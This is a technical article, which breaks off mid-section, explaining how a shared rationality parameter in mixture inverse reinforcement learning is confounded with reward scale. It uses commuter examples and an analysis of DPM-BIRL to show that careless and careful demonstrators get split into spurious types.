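# Confounding of Rationality Level and Reward in Mixture Inverse Reinforcement Learning

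## Inferring rewards from several demonstrators who make mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person or agent wants from a record of their behavior. It represents these wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. When the record comes from many people, mixture methods sort them into types and infer one reward function for each type. People make mistakes, so these methods also need an assumption about how often a person picks an option that is worse by their own standards. If the assumption is the same for everyone, the methods can put a careless person and a careful person in different types even though both want the same things.

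Two commuters drive from the same suburb to the same office every morning. Both care only about travel time and tolls, and both consider a toll as bad as three extra minutes on the road. One is attentive and takes the better of two routes nearly every day. The other is distracted, misses turnings, and ends up on the worse route two days out of five. An algorithm that works from their GPS traces could infer either that the second commuter has the same preferences but pays less attention, or that the second commuter minds tolls less. With only two routes, the traces cannot distinguish these explanations, since both fit a split of three days to two. Carelessness alone could not explain the choices if the second commuter took the worse route more than half the time. More routes would help somewhat, because a distracted driver still ranks them in the same order as the attentive one, though less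 strongly, whereas a driver with different preferences may favour a route that the attentive driver avoids.

Driving, one of the field's oldest applications, is a natural example. Ziebart and colleagues developed *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for navigation and driving data that they describe as "inherently noisy and imperfect". *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, lists both "scale" and "taste" heterogeneity among the things a travel choice model has to handle. Taste refers to the trade-offs a traveller is willing to make, and scale refers to how strongly all those preferences together show in the traveller's choices.

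### Rewards, values and the inverse problem

IRL models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of someone who acts step by step under uncertainty. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor et al., 2015) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution for the starting state, and a reward for taking each action in each state. For a commuter, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, and the transition probabilities account for the chance that a road is closed. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Most authors add a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less.

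A separate reward for every stretch of road would be hopeless to estimate in a city, so much of the literature makes the reward linear in a short list of features:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists measurable properties of taking action a in state s, and w holds one weight for each property. For the commuters, φ counts minutes and tolls, and w = (−1, −3) means they consider a toll as bad as three minutes.

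An action's own reward is a poor guide to whether the action is wise, because a pleasant side street may lead into a traffic jam. The optimal value function Q* takes the consequences into account. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total of rewards for someone who takes action a in state s and chooses perfectly from then on:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of Q*(s′, b) ]

where s′ is the next state, b ranges over the actions available there, and E averages over the states to which a might lead. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state.

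Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while IRL infers the reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an agent's preferred action leads by chance to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the preference. They also distinguish two uses for the inferred reward. It can be of interest in itself, as in models of animal and human learning, or a machine can use it to choose its own actions, as in apprenticeship learning. In both cases, the reward carries over to new conditions better than copied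 behaviour does. If a city closes a bridge, for example, a driver's weights on travel time and tolls still determine the best detour.

### The Boltzmann model of mistakes

If an IRL method insisted on perfect behaviour, a single missed turning could rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

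The rationality level β sets how strongly the values of actions influence a demonstrator's choices. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The form comes from statistical physics, as does the name "temperature" for 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choices. Some papers write α, η or c for β.

Suppose a fork offers three toll-free roads to the office, and the second and third take two and five minutes longer than the first. Leaving discounting aside, their values relative to the best road are 0, −2 and −5, and the model gives these probabilities:

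| β | Best road | Two minutes longer | Five minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% |

The bottom row describes the attentive commuter's behavior, and the row for 0.2 describes the distracted commuter's. When β is above zero, small mistakes are more common than large ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls this the important thing the model gets right about people, but acknowledges that the model misses other things.

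Without the third road, β = 0.2 gives 60% and 40% for the first two, and the 40% matches the distracted commuter's two days in five. The ratio between the first two roads stays at about three to two whether or not the third exists. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that a version of it, together with a few other axioms, singles out the Boltzmann form, which Pitis calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing an agent, not as a description of people. Independence also fails when options are similar, as routes often are. Two routes that differ by one block, for example, are barely separate options. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, used the Boltzmann form but called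 it "rather awkward and hard to justify".

Ramachandran and Amir score a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) by multiplying the probabilities of its actions. Maximum entropy methods instead put the trajectory's total reward into the exponent. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, prefer the second approach because in the first the number of junctions along a route affects the route's probability.

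The Boltzmann model also covers people who compare options without acting on them. If someone looks at two options A and B, the probability that they prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

so a reward gap of 2 again gives 60% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 2. This is the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning language models, in which annotators compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that annotators' errors are often systematic. A person who anchors on the first number they see will err in the same direction again and again, and random noise around a fixed ranking does not describe that well.

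### Types, shares and assignments

The two simplest ways to infer rewards from many demonstrators both work poorly. Fitting one reward to everyone produces a compromise that may not describe any of them. Choi and Kim point out in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) that fitting each demonstrator separately may leave too little data per person for a reliable estimate.

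A mixture model sits between the two. It assumes K types. Type k accounts for a share ρ_k of the demonstrations and has its own reward weights w_k. Each demonstration arises in two steps: chance picks a type according to the shares, and the demonstrator then acts on that type's reward, with Boltzmann noise. Nobody records the type, so the algorithm has to infer it. Given some current guess at the shares and the rewards, the probability that demonstration i belongs to type k is

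z_ik = ρ_k P(demonstration i | w_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(demonstration i | w_j)

If two types have equal shares, and a week of driving has probability 0.08 under the first type's reward and 0.02 under the second's, then the week belongs to the first type with probability 0.8.

The shares and rewards are also unknown. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) estimates them by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first computes every assignment probability from the current estimates of the shares and rewards. The second sets each type's share to the average of its assignment probabilities and refits its reward by ordinary IRL, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that type. Each trajectory has its own assignment probabilities, so one person can appear under several types. The paper's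 example is a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another.

EM requires the number of types, K, in advance, and an analyst rarely knows it. A Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model, infers the number of types along with the other unknowns. Its prior assigns demonstrations to types one at a time. Each demonstration joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already in it, or starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant called the concentration parameter. For example, if six demonstrations are in one type, three are in another, and the concentration parameter is 1, the tenth demonstration has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the first type, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a third.

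In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm multiplies these starting odds by how well each type's reward explains the demonstration, using a trial reward for the possible new type. It revisits the demonstrations many times and deletes any type that has no demonstrations left. The number of types therefore grows when existing rewards explain some of the behaviour badly and a new one explains it better. A poor fit can occur because a demonstrator wants something that the existing rewards don't capture, or because the demonstrator was inattentive.

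### From one reward to many

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method combines a prior over reward functions with one expert's actions and returns a probability distribution over that expert's reward. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues added EM clustering with a fixed number of types, and in 2012 Choi and Kim introduced Dirichlet process clustering. Arora and colleagues then combined Dirichlet process clustering with maximum entropy IRL, and Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the linear reward with a neural network. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) let a demonstrator change rewards mid-trajectory. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) group trajectories with similar movements, then infer a reward for each group. Researchers have also applied the older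 methods to people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that used EM-based IRL to divide students into subtypes, based on data about their pedagogical behaviour.

In this work, the reward varies across types, but the rationality level usually does not. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set β to 0.5 throughout, and Choi and Kim use a single confidence parameter for every trajectory and every type. Bighashdel and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues write their likelihoods without β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Outside mixtures, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, observe that earlier work on reward learning often leaves β out or fixes its value, frequently by rule of thumb. Horter and colleagues report that RLHF typically uses one β for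 all annotators and all comparisons. Convenience is part of the reason. Ramachandran and Amir remark in a footnote that the probabilities should strictly be conditional on the rationality level too, but that it is simpler to treat it as a given parameter.

The fixed β is hard to reconcile with one of the reasons for using several rewards. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, argue that one reward function may not explain human behaviour because people may be "inherently inconsistent". Some inconsistency surely comes from changing goals, but a person who pursues one goal carelessly is also inconsistent, and a single reward with a low β describes that person well.

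Babeş-Vroman and colleagues noted that much of the published work on learning from several experts assumed that all the experts had the same reward function and differed, if at all, in reliability. Their own method and most of its successors instead let the rewards differ and assume that everyone is equally reliable. The older assumption is correct for the two commuters, but a method that makes the newer one must attribute the difference between them to their rewards.

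Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf are an early exception. Their softmax model gives each demonstration its own reward function and inverse temperature β, though it does not group demonstrations into types. It also requires the values of each reward function to sum to one, which they say clearly separates the reward from the temperature parameter. Without such a constraint, scaling up the rewards would have the same effect on the demonstrator's choices as raising β.

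## Why the data fix only the product of rationality and reward size

Reward size and β are interchangeable because optimal values grow in proportion to the reward. Write Q*(s, a; r) for the optimal value function under the reward r, and let c be any positive number. The claim is that Q*(s, a; cr) = c Q*(s, a; r). To prove it, multiply the equation that defines Q* by c:

c Q*(s, a; r) = c r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of c Q*(s′, b; r) ]

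On the right, c can move inside the average because averages are linear, and inside the maximum because multiplying every option by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. The result is the defining equation for the reward cr, with c Q*(s, a; r) in place of the optimal value function. That equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so c Q*(s, a; r) must be the optimal value function for cr. Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. For a commuter, if every minute and every toll became twice as bad, every route would become twice as bad.

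Now let c equal β:

β Q*(s, a; r) = Q*(s, a; βr)

The left side is the exponent in the Boltzmann model, and r and β enter the action probabilities nowhere else. A demonstrator with reward r and rationality level β therefore chooses exactly like one with reward βr and a rationality level of 1. The probability of a whole record multiplies these action probabilities by the transition probabilities, which depend on neither r nor β. Hence

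P(data | r, β) = P(data | βr, 1)

The product βr is the effective reward. When rewards are linear, the effective weights are βw. A commuter with w = (−1, −3) and β = 2 and a commuter with w = (−4, −12) and β = 0.5 both have effective weights of (−2, −6). The trade-off between minutes and tolls is the same for both.

β means little by itself because its value depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the reward is measured in minutes and β is 2 per minute. If the analyst switches to seconds, all the rewards become 60 times larger and β falls to 1/30 per second, though the driver has not changed. Pitis observes that none of the axiom systems behind the Boltzmann form determines β, and concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale.

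### The same identity in other models

A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses noisily now but values each action as if every later choice will be perfect. The maximum causal entropy model drops that assumption. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping choices random, with weight 1/β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes may do better on the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this reasoning.

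The values in this model come from a "soft" version of Q*, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write with β as follows:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′, b)) ]

Multiply through by β and write U for β Q_soft:

U(s, a) = βr(s, a) + γ · E[ log Σ_b exp(U(s′, b)) ]

The action probabilities are proportional to exp(U), and β now appears in U only where it multiplies r. In this model β affects the demonstrator's plans as well as their random errors, so lowering β can change which action they favour. Reducing r by the same factor changes the plans in the same way.

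In trajectory-level maximum entropy, the exponent is β times the trajectory's total reward. That total is a sum, so β multiplies each reward in it, and the data can fix only these products. The usual formula omits β. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, interpret that formula as assuming a temperature of 1 and a demonstrator who ignores the future. The same argument applies to pairwise comparisons, since β(r(A) − r(B)) = βr(A) − βr(B).

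Pitis points out a practical consequence for RLHF. After fitting a reward model, developers tune the language model to maximize the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the ratio of the reward's size to the penalty's weight matters, so searching over both settings wastes effort when developers could fix one and search over the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that reward size affects the predictions of any continuous model of behaviour, not just the softmax model, unless the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward. If a continuous model ignored reward size, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave its prediction unchanged, so by continuity every reward would give the same prediction as a reward of zero. Reward size therefore affects predictions much as rationality does in the Boltzmann model, which distinguishes careless people from careful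 ones.

### What one demonstrator's choices can and cannot reveal

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, "she cares twice as much" and "she is twice as careful" give every possible GPS trace the same probability, so another year of traces would not help distinguish them. In a Bayesian analysis with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the pairs (r, β) that have the right product, but the prior alone determines how it spreads probability among those pairs.

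The data do reveal the trade-offs. Suppose the attentive commuter (β = 2) and the distracted one (β = 0.2) each face two choices on many mornings. The first is between two free roads, one of which takes two minutes longer. The second is between a toll road and a free road that takes two minutes longer. If a toll counts as three minutes, the faster road is better by two minutes in the first choice, and the free road is better by one minute in the second.

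| | Picks the faster free road | Picks the free road over the toll road |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive commuter | 98% | 88% |
| Distracted commuter | 60% | 55% |

The percentages differ widely, but the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities) are 4 and 2 for the attentive commuter and 0.4 and 0.2 for the distracted one. The first is twice the second in both rows. An analyst who knows that the first gap is two minutes can work out that the second is one minute, and therefore that a toll is equivalent to three minutes. This works for any positive, finite β.

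Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, build an estimator along these lines for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They note that a highly rational player with little at stake can look the same as a highly irrational player with a lot at stake. Their estimator first finds the ratio of the reward weights to the temperature, which the observed play determines. It then splits the ratio by assuming that the true weight vector has a known length, usually 1. They present the result as joint recovery of rewards and temperature, but the temperature estimate depends on the assumed length. If that length is five times too large, the estimated temperature is too. The reward direction can still be recovered when the length is wrong. In a simulated game with 20 actions per player and eight features, the directional error stayed low when they assumed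 lengths from a tenth to ten times the true one.

The argument so far assumes one β for all of a demonstrator's choices, but people presumably pay more attention to some choices than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives every pair of options its own attention multiplier. Any set of rewards that ranks each pair the way most of the choices do can then fit the comparison probabilities exactly, so the data leave the trade-offs undetermined as well as the scale. If people may also lean towards a default option in each pair regardless of its reward, then any rewards will fit. According to the paper, a larger reward model or more passively collected data cannot fix this.

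### Random, perverse and perfectly consistent choices

At β = 0 the effective reward is zero whatever the demonstrator wants, so the choices look the same as those of an attentive person who is indifferent between all the options. Both columns in the table above would read 50%, and the ratio of log-odds would be zero divided by zero. Normalising the reward does not help. Virk and colleagues therefore list non-uniform play among the conditions their method needs.

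A negative β describes someone who tends to pick what they like least. In a comparison, reversing the signs of both β and r leaves β(r(A) − r(B)) unchanged, so someone with a negative β who prefers A makes the same choices as someone with the opposite β and reward, who prefers B. The same is true in the trajectory-level model, and in the maximum causal entropy model if its equation allows negative β.

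When choices have later consequences, the Boltzmann model can predict different behaviour for a negative β than for a positive β with the reward reversed, because Q* takes a maximum over later choices and moving a minus sign inside a maximum turns it into a minimum. Suppose a left turn leads to a junction whose two exits are worth 10 and −10, while a right turn leads to something worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q* is 10 for left and 0 for right, so a driver with negative β favours right. If the reward is reversed and β is positive, the exits are worth −10 and 10, so Q* for left is still 10 and the driver favours left. The sign of β can therefore be inferred from the data in this example, but only if one accepts the odd premise that a self-defeating driver judges each turn by how well a perfect driver would do after it.

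Researchers rule out negative β by convention. This assumes that people tend to choose what they want, which comparison data cannot test. Skalse and Abate cite a broader result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that an algorithm will always face degenerate solutions if it learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from one stream of data and prefers the jointly simplest explanation.

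A perfectly consistent demonstrator causes the opposite problem from a random one. Suppose a commuter takes the faster of two roads on all ten mornings. The model gives this record a probability of 28% if the effective reward gap is 2, 94% if it is 5, and 99.95% if it is 10. The likelihood keeps rising with the gap and never reaches a maximum, so the estimated scale grows without bound unless a prior, a penalty or early stopping limits it. The reported estimate then depends heavily on the limiting method and its settings.

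Perfectly consistent choices also lose information about trade-offs, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gaps between options are. A driver who always takes a free road over a toll road that is two minutes faster must consider the toll worse than losing two minutes, but would make the same choices whether the toll seemed as bad as losing three minutes or thirty. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) reports the same limit for a system that learns players' utilities from how they respond to its recommendations. As β grows, the responses converge on best responses and learning the utilities becomes impossible.

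### Shaping and added constants are different ambiguities

Reward scale is not the only thing that behaviour leaves open. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes to a reward leave the predicted policy the same. For both the Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model, with β known, there are two kinds. One, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. It disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as r(s, a) does. The other is potential shaping, which replaces the reward with

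r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for an arbitrary function Φ of the state. If Φ is 5 at the town square and 0 elsewhere, the driver receives a bonus for arriving at the square and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any route, apart from the term −Φ(s) at the starting point, which is the same for every action there. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends only on differences between actions, so a term that they all share drops out. An algorithm could thus infer a fondness for the town square that the driver does not have.

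Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same everywhere. In an endless discounted problem, the constant doesn't affect behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that this is true only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If trips end on arrival, for example, a constant penalty per junction makes routes with fewer junctions more attractive.

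Shaping adds a term to the reward, whereas scaling multiplies it. Requiring the reward to be linear in minutes and tolls rules out the bonus at the town square as an explanation, because no pair of weights can produce it. Restricting the features can therefore remove the shaping ambiguity, but the scale ambiguity remains because the weight vector 2w is allowed whenever w is.

Skalse and Abate leave positive scaling off their list only because they hold β fixed. If β is unknown, scaling must be added, and the list then matches the one in another of their theorems, which states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. So even without knowing β, an analyst with unlimited Boltzmann data can learn how the demonstrator would rank every policy in that environment. If the demonstrator never errs, the data determine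 which policies are optimal but usually not how the others rank.

These theorems assume that people discount the future exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that with other kinds of discounting, including the hyperbolic discounting often attributed to people, IRL in general cannot identify even the correct optimal policy.

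### What a second environment adds

Watching the same preferences at work in another environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. Cao and colleagues start from one environment and a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with policy π. They prove that the rewards consistent with π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero shows that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, divided by β, is itself a reward that fits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that this simple estimate still differs from the true reward by shaping terms. With 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, there are 3,000 rewards to infer, but the policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. The 1,000 values of v remain free.

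Suppose a second demonstrator has the same reward but drives on a different road network, or discounts the future differently. The second policy gives a second equation of this form, with its own unknown function v but the same r. A bonus at the town square that cancels on the first network generally does not cancel on the second, where the same turns lead to the square with different probabilities. If the environments differ enough, only an added constant is undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same shaped reward, the data do not distinguish the original reward from the shaped one.

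Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test. They stack the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into one matrix, whose rank must be one less than twice the number of states. They also found cases in which no number of experts is enough. If the state includes something like the weather, which changes regardless of what the driver does, part of the reward can depend on it without affecting any choice.

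None of this fixes the scale when β is unknown. Multiplying r, both functions v and the temperature 1/β by 2 in any solution to the two equations doubles every term, so both equations still hold. Cao and colleagues can recover the reward up to a constant because they assume the temperature is known. Without that assumption, their method would recover the effective reward up to a constant. The homogeneity proof leads to the same conclusion more directly. It requires nothing of the road network and only that the discount factor γ is below 1, so it applies to every environment the demonstrator might enter with the same β.

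### Fixing β for one person and for many

The ambiguity matters little when there is only one demonstrator. An analyst who sets β to 1 when the truth is 0.2 will infer a reward one-fifth of the true size, but the trade-offs will all be right, and so will the best detour when a bridge closes. Skalse and Abate prove that, for an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only kind of error in the behavioural model under which the inferred reward is still guaranteed to rank policies correctly. Even a slightly wrong discount factor or road map can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

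This tolerance depends on the reward's scale being free to adjust. If an algorithm fixes β and also forces the weight vector to have length 1, it can represent a demonstrator who is noisier than it assumes only by changing the direction of the weights. A strong prior on the size of the weights has a similar but weaker effect.

With w = (−1, −3), the attentive commuter's effective weights are (−2, −6) and the distracted commuter's are (−0.2, −0.6). If the analyst fits each commuter separately with β = 1, the two rewards differ in scale, but the toll weight is three times the minute weight in both. A mixture, however, gives all members of a type the same weight vector. If the two commuters share a type and the algorithm assumes a common β, no scaling of that vector can match both people's choices. The algorithm can match both only by giving each commuter a separate reward.

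## How one assumed temperature turns one reward into several types

Choi and Kim's algorithm, DPM-BIRL (Dirichlet process mixture Bayesian IRL), assumes everyone has the same rationality level and infers the number of types, so it can produce a second type even if the analyst didn't specify one.

### How DPM-BIRL sorts trajectories

The prior on rewards treats every weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Choi and Kim also try a uniform prior, which suits an analyst who knows only the range of the weights. A Dirichlet process supplies the prior on groupings. The likelihood is the Boltzmann model. For a trajectory in type k it is

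P(trajectory | r_k, η) = Π_h exp(η Q*(s_h, a_h; r_k)) / Σ_b exp(η Q*(s_h, b; r_k))

where the product runs over the steps h of the trajectory. Here η is the confidence parameter, Choi and Kim's name for β. Unlike the reward, it has no subscript k, because one value serves every type and every trajectory.

The posterior over groupings and rewards has no simple formula, so DPM-BIRL samples from it with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes its states follow the posterior in the long run. Each pass has two steps.

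The first step goes through the trajectories one at a time and proposes a type for each, using the Dirichlet process's prior odds. If the proposal is a new type, the algorithm draws a reward for it from the prior. It then accepts the move with probability

min{ 1, P(trajectory | proposed reward, η) / P(trajectory | current reward, η) }

This ratio contains only the two likelihoods, both computed with the same η, because the proposal already accounts for the sizes of the types. If a trajectory is noisier than its type's reward predicts, the algorithm cannot lower η for that trajectory alone, so reassignment can raise its likelihood only by giving it a different reward.

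The second step updates each type's reward. Write f(r) for the prior density of r multiplied by the likelihood of all the trajectories in the type. The algorithm proposes

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(r) + τε

where τ sets the step size and ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term moves the reward towards values that fit the type's members better, and the random term keeps the sampler exploring. A second accept-or-reject test corrects for the fact that the gradient makes some moves more likely than their reversals. This update uses the shared η too, since η is part of every likelihood in f.

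DPM-BIRL can also infer a reward for a trajectory observed after fitting. It averages the stored rewards, weighting each by the size of its type and by how well the reward explains the new trajectory. The average also includes one reward fitted to the new trajectory alone. The reward inferred for a careless newcomer will therefore come mostly from whichever type contains the earlier careless people.

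### Twenty commuters with the same trade-off

Suppose twenty commuters answer a survey with two kinds of question. In a walking question, they say whether they would switch to a route with ten minutes less walking. In a riding question, they say whether they would switch to one with ten minutes less on the bus. Nothing else about the route changes, so "yes" is always the better answer. All twenty consider a minute of walking as bad as two minutes of riding. Ten answer carefully, with effective weights of (2.4, 1.2) for the walking and riding savings. The other ten answer carelessly, with effective weights of (0.6, 0.3), so their β is a quarter of the careful group's.

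An answer has no later consequences, so Q* is just the reward. With η set to 1, the model's probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−w)), where w is the weight on the saving in question. The two groups' true probabilities are:

| | Yes to less walking | Yes to less riding |
|---|---|---|
| Careful commuters | 92% | 77% |
| Noisy commuters | 65% | 57% |

Each commuter answers 30 questions of each kind. One of the noisy commuters says yes to 19 walking questions and 17 riding questions. Suppose the sampler has assigned this person to a type with weights (2.4, 1.2), which predict about 27.5 and 23 yeses. Weights of (0.6, 0.3) make the actual answers about 200,000 times more likely, so the sampler would always accept a proposed move to a type with those weights. It would accept the reverse move about once in 200,000 proposals.

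If no such type exists yet, the new reward can start as a poor guess. Weights of (0, 0), which describe someone who cares about neither walking nor riding, make this person's answers about 55,000 times more likely than the careful weights do. Once the trajectory has moved to the new type, the gradient step can improve that type's reward.

The gradient step cannot fix a type that contains all twenty commuters. Its weights settle near (1.27, 0.71), which gives a predicted yes rate of 78% on walking questions. Each group of ten answers 300 of these questions. The careful group gives about 41 more yeses than predicted, and the noisy group about 41 fewer. These differences cancel in the gradient, so the weights stay where they are even though they fit neither group.

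### Free, capped and fixed-length weights

The two inferred types depend on how freely the weights can grow. The table shows the best-fitting weights for η = 1 when both groups answer in their expected proportions. The ratio is the walking weight divided by the riding weight, and its true value is 2.

| Limit on the weights | Careful type | Ratio | Noisy type | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.40, 1.20) | 2.00 | (0.60, 0.30) | 2.00 |
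| No weight above 1 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0.60, 0.30) | 2.00 |
| Length exactly 1 | (0.84, 0.54) | 1.58 | (0.90, 0.43) | 2.10 |

With no limit, the two weight vectors point in the same direction, and the careful group's is four times as long. Both give the correct trade-off, and only the number of types is misleading. With unlimited data, an analyst who rescaled both vectors to length 1 after fitting would find them identical. In a real sample, they would rarely match. Even with all 600 answers from the noisy ten, the estimated ratio has a standard error of nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for the careful ten. Estimated ratios of 1.3 and 2.1 would be unsurprising, and they would look like two different attitudes to walking.

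A uniform prior from −1 to 1 caps the size of each weight at 1, which distorts the estimate for the careful type. Fitting that type's answers requires weights of 2.4 and 1.2, so both end up at 1, and the result describes people who mind walking and riding equally. Raising η to 2.4 or more would remove the problem here, because the cap applies to w, while the choices depend only on ηw.

Fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 produces errors in both types. A vector of length 2.68 would fit the careful commuters' answers. With length 1 and the true ratio of weights, the model predicts too few yeses, by 21 percentage points for walking questions and 16 for riding questions. These shortfalls are much closer to equal than the two weights are, so shifting some weight from walking to riding without changing the length improves the likelihood. For the noisy commuters, the model predicts too many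 yeses, so the likelihood improves when weight shifts from riding to walking.

No single η is right for both groups. If the analyst sets it to 2.68, the careful type has exactly the right length, 1, but the noisy type's ratio rises to about 4.7.

A normal prior causes a weaker form of the same effect by pulling large weights towards its mean. Under a standard normal prior, one careful commuter's 60 answers give a ratio of about 1.76, while one noisy commuter's give 1.99. When all ten careful commuters share a type, their combined answers offset most of the prior's influence and the ratio rises to 1.96.

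Fitting a single type to all twenty commuters does not help either. Its ratio is 1.78, even though its weights have no limit. The careful commuters say yes to 92% of walking questions, and near 100% even a large increase in the weight raises the percentage only slightly. Averaging their percentage with the noisy group's therefore puts the pooled walking weight 15% below the average of the two groups' effective weights, while the pooled riding weight is only 5% below.

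These errors can change a decision. Suppose route A saves 10 minutes of walking and route B saves 18 minutes of riding. All 20 commuters are better off with A, because 10 minutes of walking are worth 20 minutes of riding to them. The estimate is only 15.8 minutes for the fixed-length careful type, which favours B, and 21 minutes for the fixed-length noisy type, which favours A. A planner who trusted these types would send the noisy group by A and wrongly send the careful group, whose answers were more reliable, by B. The estimate for the pooled type is 17.8 minutes, which narrowly favours B for everyone. The estimate for the capped careful type favours B whenever B saves more than 10 minutes of riding.

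### Why a Dirichlet process prefers the split

Under a Dirichlet process, a better fit isn't always enough to add a type, because the prior favours large groups. For the twenty commuters, one can compare the gain in fit with the prior's penalty by hand, measuring both in nats. A nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of a probability, so a gain of 1 nat in fit makes the data about 2.7 times more likely.

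Take the case without limits on the weights. Write p_c and p_n for the probabilities with which careful and noisy commuters say yes to one kind of question, and p̄ for their average. The expected gain in log-likelihood from separating the groups is

600 × [ H(p̄) − (H(p_c) + H(p_n)) / 2 ]

where 600 is the number of answers to that kind of question and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Walking questions contribute 34 nats and riding questions 13, for a total of about 47.

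The cost comes partly from the prior on groupings. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, give a formula in which the prior probability of dividing people into t groups of sizes n₁, …, n_t is proportional to

α^t × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_t − 1)!

where α is the concentration parameter. With α = 1, one group of twenty has weight 19!, and two particular groups of ten have weight 9! × 9!. The first is about 924,000 times larger, a difference of 13.7 nats.

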